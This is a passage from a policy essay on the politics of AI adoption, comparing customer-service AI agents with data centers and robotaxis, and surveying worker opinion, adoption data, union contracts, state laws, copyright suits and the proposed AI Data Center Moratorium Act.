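### From a subscription to an unfilled job

The head of customer service will probably start with a supplier the company already pays. Firms that sell help-desk software now offer AI agents as an extra, so the purchase may only require changing an existing contract. Some suppliers charge by results. Intercom, for example, introduced its agent at 99 cents per resolved customer question, which lets a company begin without a large budget request.

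The company's security team then checks which customer records the agent can read and where the supplier stores them. Its lawyers check who pays if the agent gives a wrong answer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false information about fares. Either department can stop the purchase, but their job is to protect the company from leaks and lawsuits, and nobody asks them to consider whether the staff would be better off without the agent.

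The next step is a pilot in which the agent handles one kind of question, such as when a sofa will arrive, and passes everything else to a person. Managers look at how many conversations it resolves and how often customers demand a human. If they like the results, they let it handle returns, then refunds, then changes to orders. Each extension may be a change of settings, so there is no particular day when the agent takes over.

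Customer service staff change jobs often, so a company can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. If 30% of a 400-person team leave in a year and the company replaces only one in three, it loses 120 people, hires 40 and ends the year with 320. After a second year at the same rates it has 256, and more than a third of the jobs have gone.

US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff, but the notice doesn't give anyone the power to refuse it. A company that shrinks its workforce by hiring fewer people doesn't have to give notice. If a company has outsourced its call center, the lost jobs may be at a contractor in Manila, whose staff can't vote where the company has its headquarters.

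Some evidence suggests that managers think about AI in this way. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which managers at 1,435 German firms considered using AI instead of hiring one more entry-level employee, so they were deciding whether to create a job rather than whether to cut one. They were less willing to use AI when the tasks were more complex, and they wanted more human oversight for those tasks. They expected AI to reduce the hiring of experienced staff too, but by significantly less. Managers may not do what they say in a survey.

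Some employers do announce that they have replaced workers with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) mentions that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer support agents with AI. The public knows about it largely because the chief executive, Marc Benioff, discussed it in an interview. Unlike a furniture company, Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to advertise the cut.

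### Three decisions compared

The table compares the furniture company's agent with a data center, which needs the local approvals described earlier, and with a robotaxi fleet.

| | Data center | Robotaxi fleet | Customer service agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must agree | Zoning officials, utilities and permit agencies, and often a council that grants tax relief | A state agency or legislature, and in some places a city council | The company's managers, lawyers and security staff, and the supplier |
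| Is the decision public? | Mostly, though early talks may be secret | Mostly, through permit proceedings, hearings and votes | No |
| Who may lose | Neighbors, and customers of the same electric utility | Taxi and rideshare drivers | Current staff, applicants who never get an interview, and customers who wanted a person |
| How fast can the owner reverse it? | Slowly, once construction has started | Within days, by withdrawing the cars | Within hours, but rehiring and training staff takes months |
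| Can it move? | A proposal can, but a finished building can't | The cars can, but they can't serve the old city from the new one | Yes, to another data center or supplier, often without customers noticing |

The differences in the last two rows affect whether opponents have a deadline. A data center will stand for decades, so its neighbors know they must stop it before construction. That gives them a deadline and a reason to attend a particular meeting. The furniture company can switch its agent off at any time, or hire people again as Klarna did. Because the decision is never final, opponents have no deadline for stopping it. The company can also try again a year later with a better agent.

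The table simplifies the position of employees, because a union contract or a national labor law can give them a say in new software. But most American customer service workers have no union, and the furniture company could complete every step above without consulting its staff.

### Whom workers blame

People who lose a job seldom blame AI, according to the limited polling on the question. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) reports on 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year. 73% said AI had nothing to do with the loss, 13% thought it had played a part, and the rest weren't sure. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points.

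Employers have since become more willing to name AI as the cause. Forkast cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, showing that employers attributed 31% of the job cuts they announced in June 2026, or 14,029 jobs, to AI. But neither workers nor employers are reliable sources on the cause. Workers often can't see why a manager cut a position, and executives may credit AI with a cut that had other causes. They do this because investors like to hear it, and the practice is common enough to have a name, "AI washing".

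Before the current wave of AI, the political scientist Nicole Wu proposed that workers threatened by automation blame foreigners. In *Misattributed blame*, she took 2,652 respondents from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey, and matched their jobs to estimates of how easily computers could take them over. People in jobs rated easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she accounted for education, income, party and several other differences.

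The association was moderate. In a weighted version of Wu's analysis, moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top multiplied the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.5 for immigration and 1.4 for trade. Some of these workers might have opposed trade because it had hurt them, so Wu looked separately at occupations with little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found a similar pattern. But the survey didn't directly ask people what they thought threatened their own jobs. It did ask an open question about the country's most important problem, and only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

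Political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether workers oppose trade because they don't know about automation. In three survey experiments for her 2019 paper "No Rage Against the Machines", she gave people information about automation, which convinced them that it threatened American jobs. But the information "did not decrease opposition to globalization", in her words, or increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). The result was the same in each experiment, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

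Zhang's result casts doubt on the idea that workers simply blame the wrong thing. *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, a later paper by Wu (2023), suggests instead that Americans view technology favorably even when they worry about losing jobs to it, so they look for other policies that might protect them, such as restrictions on foreigners. In an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik that fits this account, people who heard about workers losing their jobs to new technology became more supportive of trade protection, even though they had just learned that trade wasn't the cause. A worker may therefore understand what happened and still ask for a tariff, because politicians are offering tariffs but no vote on the software.

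The main review of this research, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022), puts part of the responsibility on politicians. Populist parties campaign against trade and immigration, where they can point to a group of people and propose border controls or tariffs. Machines are a less satisfying target, and the usual remedy, retraining, takes a lot of effort from the worker. Automation also tends to be gradual, whereas a refugee crisis or a trade agreement is a recognizable event. Gallego and Kurer cite a study of German industry in which existing workers kept their jobs when robots were introduced, but younger people were not hired. The furniture company's staff would shrink in much the same way.

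The review covers mostly robots and older computer systems, and it describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies find that workers at risk want more government spending on unemployment benefits, while others find no effect on their economic views.

Experiments about newer AI have given fairly similar results. Anil Menon and Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause large job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that the earlier dates generally didn't worry people more than the later ones. Taken together, the warnings increased concern about unemployment but didn't change support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

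*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that measured action as well as opinion, with 11,418 people surveyed in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. Everyone could then choose a petition to sign on Change.org. Among people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

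The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. The most popular petition among those who signed was the balanced one, which called for both promoting AI and protecting workers.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue makes people less likely to act, which would help explain why parties avoid it. That conclusion is broader than their main result, a fall of about 3 points in willingness to sign among people who had read a statement that wasn't pessimistic. A politician campaigning against AI would presumably use the pessimistic one. The survey also predates the data center disputes of 2026, which gave people a local example of AI to oppose. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial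 intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a separate study suggesting that beliefs about AI's economic effects already follow party lines, and that politicians could easily exploit this.

Showing people the software may matter more than telling them about it. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is the best evidence here for the attention claim, because the videos made the software concrete to workers without involving a building.

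Workers are aware of the risk. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that people worry most about automation in the same occupations where early evidence suggests it might happen. The average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026). But workers mostly lack a way to act on that concern. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argued that negative feelings about AI were still far from becoming concrete political demands, and that AI was not yet among Americans' 20 most important issues. By the November midterms, most voters called data centers a major factor in their vote. The two findings aren't directly comparable, but data centers were something voters could try to block.

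### The opponents are also users

Opponents of a data center don't lose any AI services if they win. Opposing the software itself is harder for people who find it useful, who may include workers whose jobs are at risk.

Customer service is a good example. For "Generative AI at Work" (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best ones gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

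A new employee at the furniture company might welcome a tool that finds the returns policy while an angry customer waits. The same tool may later allow the company to hire fewer beginners. It helps current employees immediately, while much of the harm falls later on applicants they have never met. A campaign against the tool would have to persuade its users to give up that help for the sake of strangers.

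Using AI seems to improve people's opinion of it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain tried generative AI. Those who did became more positive about the technology and didn't feel more at risk from it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

People can also like AI in general but fear for their own jobs. *What is Work For?* found that in Denmark and especially India, people who used AI at work saw more risk to their own jobs than people who didn't, by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person). Yet they saw less threat to society, by 0.17 standard deviations. Both differences are small, and people may have started using AI because they already held these views.

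Polls suggest the wider public is also ambivalent. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. According to CBS News, most Americans expect AI to take away jobs, but majorities also see medical advances and making tasks simpler as good reasons to encourage its use.

People who gain from technology can matter politically without being rich. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, describes the many skilled workers who have gained slowly but steadily from computers at work. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, an earlier survey by Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), found little overall support for slowing the adoption of workplace technology, although people who worried about it did want to slow it down. A union that wants to restrict an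 AI agent will therefore have some supporters, but it can't count on the support of most of its own members.

### Why coal miners could stop a country

Workers don't need a public hearing if they can stop something that others depend on, as dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts did in 2024. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that the physical route a fuel takes helps determine whether workers have this power.

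Coal mining required many workers, who worked underground where managers couldn't easily watch them. Trains carried the coal along a few main lines to factories, power stations and ports. Miners, railway workers and dockworkers could cut off much of a country's energy by refusing to work at a few places. Mitchell thinks this helps explain how workers in industrial countries won the vote, social insurance and other reforms in the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

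Oil required fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground under closer supervision. Pumps and pipelines replaced much of the labor that coal had needed. If a strike closed one port, a tanker could sail to another. Mitchell compared coal's routes to a branching tree, where one cut stops everything beyond it, and oil's to an electrical grid, where supply can flow around a break.

Mitchell's contrast between coal and oil has exceptions. Striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1978 and 1979, and tankers still have to pass through a few narrow straits. Coal miners also needed strong unions to make use of their position. But Mitchell's question about where someone could stand to stop a system is useful for software.

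The furniture company's employees are in a weak position. If they strike after the pilot succeeds, the agent can keep answering the simpler questions, and the company has a reason to give it more of the work. If a fault or a protest closes one data center, the supplier can send the company's requests to another. The staff still have some power while the agent depends on them for difficult cases, so they would do best to bargain early, before they can be sure the agent will threaten their jobs.

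Further up the supply chain, AI looks more like coal, because it needs scarce chips from a few large factories. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that workers at Samsung Electronics, a leading maker of memory chips, threatened to strike over the company's profits from the AI boom. They won a deal, and the South Korean stock market rose on the news.

The Samsung workers could make a credible threat because they had a union and their employer's revenue equaled more than 12% of the country's economic output. They used that power to ask for a larger share of the AI profits. They had no obvious reason to demand less AI, since demand for it had enriched their company. People who could block AI's supplies often earn their living from them. Customer service workers have more reason to object but can't block much.

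### How fast the software has spread

Among individuals, AI software has spread almost as widely as we would expect if a lack of public veto points were enough to make a technology spread quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million a year later. Anyone with a phone can start using it without permission from an employer or a government.

Companies have been much slower. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms, although adoption seldom grows at a steady rate.

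The Census figure counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a bank, so it understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. It also counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as one that has replaced its call center. Hartley and colleagues put the share of workers who used generative AI at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30s, which is higher than the Census figure but also gives little indication of how much they used it.

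The reported effects of AI on people's work vary widely between industries. *It's You, Not Me* (Akana, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that asked people whether AI was affecting their own job or career. In information, professional and business services, slightly more people agreed than disagreed. In retail and sales, many more disagreed than agreed, and the gap was even wider in construction.

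Evidence about lost jobs is harder to interpret, partly because of the unfilled positions described above. A Stanford team led by Brynjolfsson has used payroll records to look for these losses. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* reports that the team's data cover 4.6 million workers in 730 occupations. They show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year, while exposed jobs as a whole had shrunk by only 0.2%. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen put the employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

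Other economists dispute how much of this is due to AI. Platformer notes that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Companies may also be reluctant to train beginners remotely, or may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Either would affect many of the same office jobs that AI can do.

Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI as the technology spread, and found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job postings. The layoff result is consistent with the Stanford data, because an employer that stops replacing people who leave doesn't lay anyone off, but job postings should then fall. Postings might hold steady across an occupation if employers advertised fewer jobs for beginners and more for experienced staff, although the German managers in *Will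 AI Replace Juniors?* expected AI to reduce both kinds of hiring. The payroll data show a gap for young workers, but how much of it AI has caused is still uncertain.

### How companies slow themselves down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expected slow adoption even without public opposition. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI research from building useful products, and from the time people and organizations need to change how they work. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but a hospital or an insurance company may take years to reorganize around it.

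Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that many people may use AI without using it much. They cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

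The furniture company would meet similar problems on a small scale. Its agent can't issue a refund until someone connects it to the payment system. The written returns policy may be out of date, while experienced staff know which exceptions the company really allows. Someone has to check the agent's answers and help the customers it has confused. If it wrongly offers someone a free sofa, a manager may again restrict it to answering questions about delivery dates.

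The record in customer service so far mostly supports them. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, write that AI has "arguably already conquered customer service and consumer sales". But most of the service leaders in Gartner's survey hadn't cut staff because of AI. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of German tax firms, also distinguishes the tasks software could do from those employers have given it. Cost, law and the organization of the firm help determine how many of the tasks software could do are given to it.

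There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. The furniture company already has computers and an internet connection, so it doesn't have to rebuild anything. A new competitor could open with an AI agent instead of hiring 400 people, and the older company might then have to follow or lose business. AI tools can also write some of the software that connects an agent to a payment system. A developer that uses its own AI internally avoids many of these delays, since its engineers know the system well and it has no outside supplier to vet.

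*AI as Normal Technology* also dates from April 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Better agents remove obstacles caused by mistakes and limited ability, but they do less about unclear liability or a manager who doesn't want to lose half a department. The Census figures fit the essay's prediction of slow change, but they also fit the early part of a much faster rise, so they can't yet settle the disagreement.

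Workers also get less protection when a company delays automation for its own reasons than neighbors get when a town refuses a project. The developer that withdrew its data center plan in Prosper, Texas, can try again only in public. The furniture company's lawyers could reject an agent in March and approve a better one in September, and the staff might not find out until a colleague left and the job wasn't advertised.

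## Where opponents have limited software

Hollywood's screenwriters won the kind of protection that the furniture company's staff lacked. In 2023 their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike for 146 days, and the studios agreed to written limits on AI. Other groups have restricted software through professional licensing, employment law, lawsuits and public purchasing. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that people can stop only technology that has a physical location.

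### Contracts in Hollywood

Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had wanted to put off negotiating over AI until 2026. Under the contract they eventually signed, AI can't write or rewrite literary material, according to the guild's summary, quoted by Rutgers. A studio therefore can't generate a script with a chatbot and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. It must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers can use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

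Accounts differ on whether the contract lets studios train AI on scripts. Schurman, a labor expert quoted by Rutgers, says it prevents the use of writers to "train AI". Fortune reports that the contract doesn't prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own, and that writers kept the right to claim that such training exploits their work. The guild's next contract suggests Fortune is right, because it sets conditions for licensing scripts as training material, and a complete ban would have left nothing to license.

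Negotiators reached that next contract in about three weeks (OnLabor, 2026), and 90.38% of voting members approved it in April 2026 (WGA, 2026). Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that the contract keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train generative AI. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the guild's summary fairly light on AI. The largest gain was $321 million for the health fund, and the guild's West Coast president spoke of a shrinking industry, so writers may have put health care ahead of further limits on AI. The contract runs until May 1, 2030, and unless both sides agree to change it, the same terms will apply to whatever AI systems the studios have by then.

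The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023, for 118 days. Its settlement required studios to get an actor's informed consent and pay them before using their digital replica. Video game performers, who work under a separate agreement, needed a strike of about 11 months to get similar terms in 2025.

Actors can detect a breach more easily than writers can, because audiences can see a copied face or hear a copied voice. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a labor charge over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game Fortnite. The estate of the actor James Earl Jones had approved the voice, but the union argued that the company should have bargained before replacing performers' work.

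A script doesn't show whether AI helped write it. If an executive asks a chatbot for ten plots and presents one as his own idea, the writer has only the studio's word for where it came from. Detection software is little help. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text in 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

### Licensing and employment law

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, about seven months after a legislator introduced the bill. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They can use AI for scheduling and billing, and in some cases for notes, but they can't let it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

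The department can find violations through advertising and complaints. This works well against a company that sells an AI therapist, because the company has to tell customers what it is selling. One such app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators that the law had left general chatbots alone. The complaint has some merit, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce hasn't bought anything labeled therapy, and the state is unlikely to find out about the conversation.

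On September 30, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. He had vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which contained a similar rule, in October 2025.

A fired worker may find it hard to prove a breach. If a manager approved the software's recommendation, the worker can't easily tell whether the manager studied the case or just clicked a button. An investigator would need internal records, such as how many dismissals the manager approved that morning and whether he ever rejected one. The ban also wouldn't stop the furniture company from shrinking its staff by not replacing people who leave.

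German employees can intervene earlier. In workplaces with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them to management. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts have interpreted this broadly, so it covers much ordinary office software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

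An AI customer service agent that records how quickly each employee handles a difficult case would probably need the works council's consent. The council could demand that managers not use those records to discipline anyone, and the negotiations could delay the launch by months. The council couldn't forbid the company to automate the work, but it could usually insist on negotiating compensation if the company planned large job cuts. Council members work in the same offices as everyone else, so they have a good chance of noticing software that management didn't mention.

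A works council's power to block software depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor people. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg ruled that a works council had no right to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used it in a web browser through their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they typed.

### Copyright suits

Authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 reached a $1.5 billion settlement about a year later. The company had downloaded millions of pirated books. It agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works and to destroy the pirated files.

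The settlement didn't stop Anthropic from training its models on books. In June 2025, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, an exception to copyright that doesn't require the author's permission. The case therefore restricted how developers could acquire books, but they could still buy copies and train on them. In another case the same week, a different judge ruled for Meta because the authors hadn't shown enough harm to the market for their books, although he thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

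An earlier lawsuit stopped a product. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using Westlaw material to build an AI research tool. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, four years before a judge rejected its main fair use defense. A company with Anthropic's money can pay such costs and keep operating.

Copyright owners may discover that a developer copied their work when a model reproduces it nearly word for word. Otherwise, they depend largely on a court to make the developer hand over its records. The writers who sued Anthropic knew that some AI companies had used pirated collections, but the lawsuit established how many books Anthropic had taken. People who lose paid work to the finished model generally can't get records this way unless they also own something the developer copied.

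### Cameras on poles

Cities have ended contracts for software that came with cameras. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, and software that reads the license plates and lets police search them. Departments can share their records, so an officer in one state may be able to look for a car in another. The New Republic mentions the "ongoing backlash against Flock cameras" alongside the opposition to data centers.

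Opposition grew in 2025, after the news site 404 Media published search records showing that local police had looked up cars for federal immigration authorities. The elected board of Oak Park, a Chicago suburb, voted that August to end its contract with Flock. Nearby Evanston shut down its cameras the same month, after a state audit found that Flock had given a federal border agency access to Illinois data.

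Residents could check whether Flock complied. The company removed most of its Evanston cameras, then reinstalled them without the city's permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras until Flock took them away. Volunteers elsewhere have mapped thousands of plate readers on the website DeFlock. But people can't tell who searches the data by looking at the cameras, and the public learned who did only from the search records.

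A council vote against a surveillance contract doesn't always end the surveillance. Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract extension in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running under a free extension that didn't need council approval.

Clearview AI, like Flock, sells surveillance to the police, but its facial recognition software needs no camera of its own. An officer uploads a photograph and the software searches billions of images collected from the internet. Hundreds of police agencies had used it before The New York Times described it in January 2020, and BuzzFeed News later found that some officers had tried it without their superiors' knowledge. A city council could hardly vote on software it didn't know its officers were using.

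### What the opponents had in common

In nearly every case, an organized group confronted an identifiable employer, seller or buyer in a place where someone had the power to impose a decision.

| Limit | Organized group | Who had to comply | Where the group won it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hollywood contracts | Writers' and actors' unions | Studios and game companies | Contract talks backed by strikes |
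| Illinois therapy law | Professional associations | Therapists and sellers of therapy | State legislature |
| California firing law | Labor unions | Employers | State legislature, after a veto |
| German workplace agreements | Works councils | The council's own employer | Talks, with a conciliation board if they fail |
| Anthropic settlement | Authors suing as a group | One AI developer | Federal court |
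| Flock cancellations | Residents and civil liberties groups | Local police and one supplier | City government |

Most customer service workers have no union, need no license and don't own the conversations that an AI agent learns from. Opponents have managed to limit software, but mainly where people had built a union, a licensing system or a property right long before AI arrived. The dockworkers' port contract fits the same pattern.

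These limits also allow most uses of AI. A studio can use AI for budgets and marketing, and a therapist can use it for billing. Only the writers' contract and the Illinois law come close to reserving a job for people.

Enforcement usually depends on someone knowing enough to complain. A neighbor can see a data center going up without a permit, but an applicant rejected by software gets the same short email as one rejected by a person. Employees can also use AI without telling their managers, so even an employer that wants to comply may not know what its staff are doing. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep records and let auditors inspect them, but regulators would still need to know which companies to inspect, and an auditor can't examine a conversation on an employee's own phone.

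### Holding up construction to get rules for software

Because software is hard to police directly, some politicians want to use data centers as leverage. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, presents the act as a way to slow AI so that democracy can catch up.

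The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide, including work already in progress. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, whether or not they run AI.

The halt would continue until Congress passed laws that meet a long list of conditions and expressly end it. AI products would need federal approval before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centers could not raise consumers' electric bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable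 laws.

The energy secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to enforce the halt. A construction site is much easier to find than an employer using AI to fire people, which is part of the appeal of regulating buildings.

The bill would leave existing data centers running, so the furniture company could keep its AI agent. The agent's supplier would have trouble adding capacity in the United States. But the approval rule would eventually require a public decision before a product reaches its users, a step that office software now lacks.

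The moratorium's advantage is that it would change what happens when Congress does nothing, though the strategy may look roundabout because a Congress willing to pass a moratorium could pass the worker protections instead. AI companies can now keep building and selling while legislators argue, so delay suits them. Delay would cost them money under a moratorium, giving them a reason to support a law that lifted it. Opponents of robotaxis in Washington, D.C., already had this advantage under existing law, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to win a majority to create it.

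The conditions might also be too broad to work as a bargaining position. Congress could write a rule on electric bills, but hardly anyone could guarantee that AI won't displace workers. A company that saw no realistic way to meet the conditions would do better to fight the legislation or build abroad than to negotiate.

### Three views of the leverage

Dave Karpf, who writes about the history of technology companies' predictions, argues for fighting data centers to weaken the AI industry. He calls this a "bankshot", after the billiards shot that bounces off a cushion to reach its target. Karpf was replying to the columnist David Wallace-Wells, who doubted that disputes over data center sites could address people's fear that a few technology billionaires would make them obsolete.

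Karpf accepts that excessive energy use isn't among his ten greatest worries about AI. He believes AI is a financial bubble that depends on a steady supply of new products and confident predictions. He argues that local opposition slows construction and makes the industry's success seem less inevitable, so investors stop funding it. After the crash, AI executives would have less political power, and the public could write better rules.

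He compares this with the use of copyright claims against sexual deepfakes. Copyright wasn't designed for that purpose, but a victim who claims a copyright violation may get an image removed faster than one who complains of harassment. Similarly, opponents of AI treat it as a zoning issue because state and local officials are the most likely to listen.

Several steps in Karpf's argument are uncertain. Investors may not be in a bubble, and if they are, it could burst for reasons unrelated to zoning. A shortage of data centers could also help companies that already own many of them, since they could charge more. A crash would not necessarily lead to regulation, either. Amazon survived the dot-com crash of 2000, which Karpf considers a milder precedent than the 2008 financial crisis, and became far more powerful.

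Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause has little value unless officials use it to collect data, make companies disclose more and negotiate with residents. It warns that moratoriums won't slow projects already under construction or reduce demand for computing, and that broad bans could damage the digital economy. It recommends audits, reporting requirements, protection for electricity customers and agreements that share the benefits with host communities.

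Most of that advice concerns the data centers themselves. A town could get every protection Brookings recommends while a local employer replaced its office staff with AI. The advice is useful to a council that wants to use its moratorium well, but it doesn't address Karpf's goal, which is to put pressure on the industry more than to get a better-run data center.

Schneier and Sanders argue that opposing data centers should be only a starting point, and they worry that opponents will win concessions on construction but overlook how companies use AI. They point out that the market for business software is about twice as large as this year's spending on data centers, and that AI companies hope to capture the value of whole industries. They would tax AI computation, ask states to restrict irresponsible uses and support publicly controlled AI.

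The federal record gives their argument some support. President Trump's December 2025 order targeted state AI laws but largely spared those on data centers, as one would expect if rules on software worried the industry and its allies more. The politics of local control could also explain this. Still, the companies have not welcomed the fight over buildings, and they and their allies heavily outspent opponents in the November ballot campaigns.

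The two aims can also reinforce each other. If disputes over data centers bring people into politics who later demand rules for software, Schneier and Sanders will get what they want. The bills before Congress since the election are an early sign of whether that is happening.

### The moratorium bill after the elections

When the bill's sponsors announced it, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, listed in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, called for a national moratorium the same day, according to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*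 (Siegel, 2026). A week later, the committee was preparing to vote on data center energy legislation that didn't include a moratorium, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026).

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House members demanded at a press conference that Congress pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that they included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how most major bills reach the House floor. With Pallone and McGovern in line to lead their committees, the bill now has a better chance of a hearing in 2027.

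Some Republicans are also interested in a national data center moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act on one before losing its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But several of the possible allies Newsweek lists want narrower measures. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoria, and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide one. Matt Hasan, an economist who opposes a national halt, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability isn't the same as one prepared to stop construction nationally.

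The current bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump would probably veto it, and to override him they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. The sponsors would first have to persuade many Democrats, because the House version had only about 20 cosponsors after the election.

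A bill on the burdens of data centers is more likely to pass. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine his proposals on electricity costs, water use, secrecy agreements and farmland into what he calls a "mega data center bill" (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). The House Energy and Commerce Committee has already approved one of his milder measures, on energy costs. The package would help residents with many of the problems they raise at hearings, but it wouldn't restrict how anyone uses AI. If Congress passed it and did nothing more, Schneier and Sanders would have been right to worry.

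Sanders has also tried to regulate software directly. In September 2026 he introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause work on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. Heffernan says in a hostile opinion piece, in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, that neither chamber had held a hearing or vote on it.

### Can states still regulate software?

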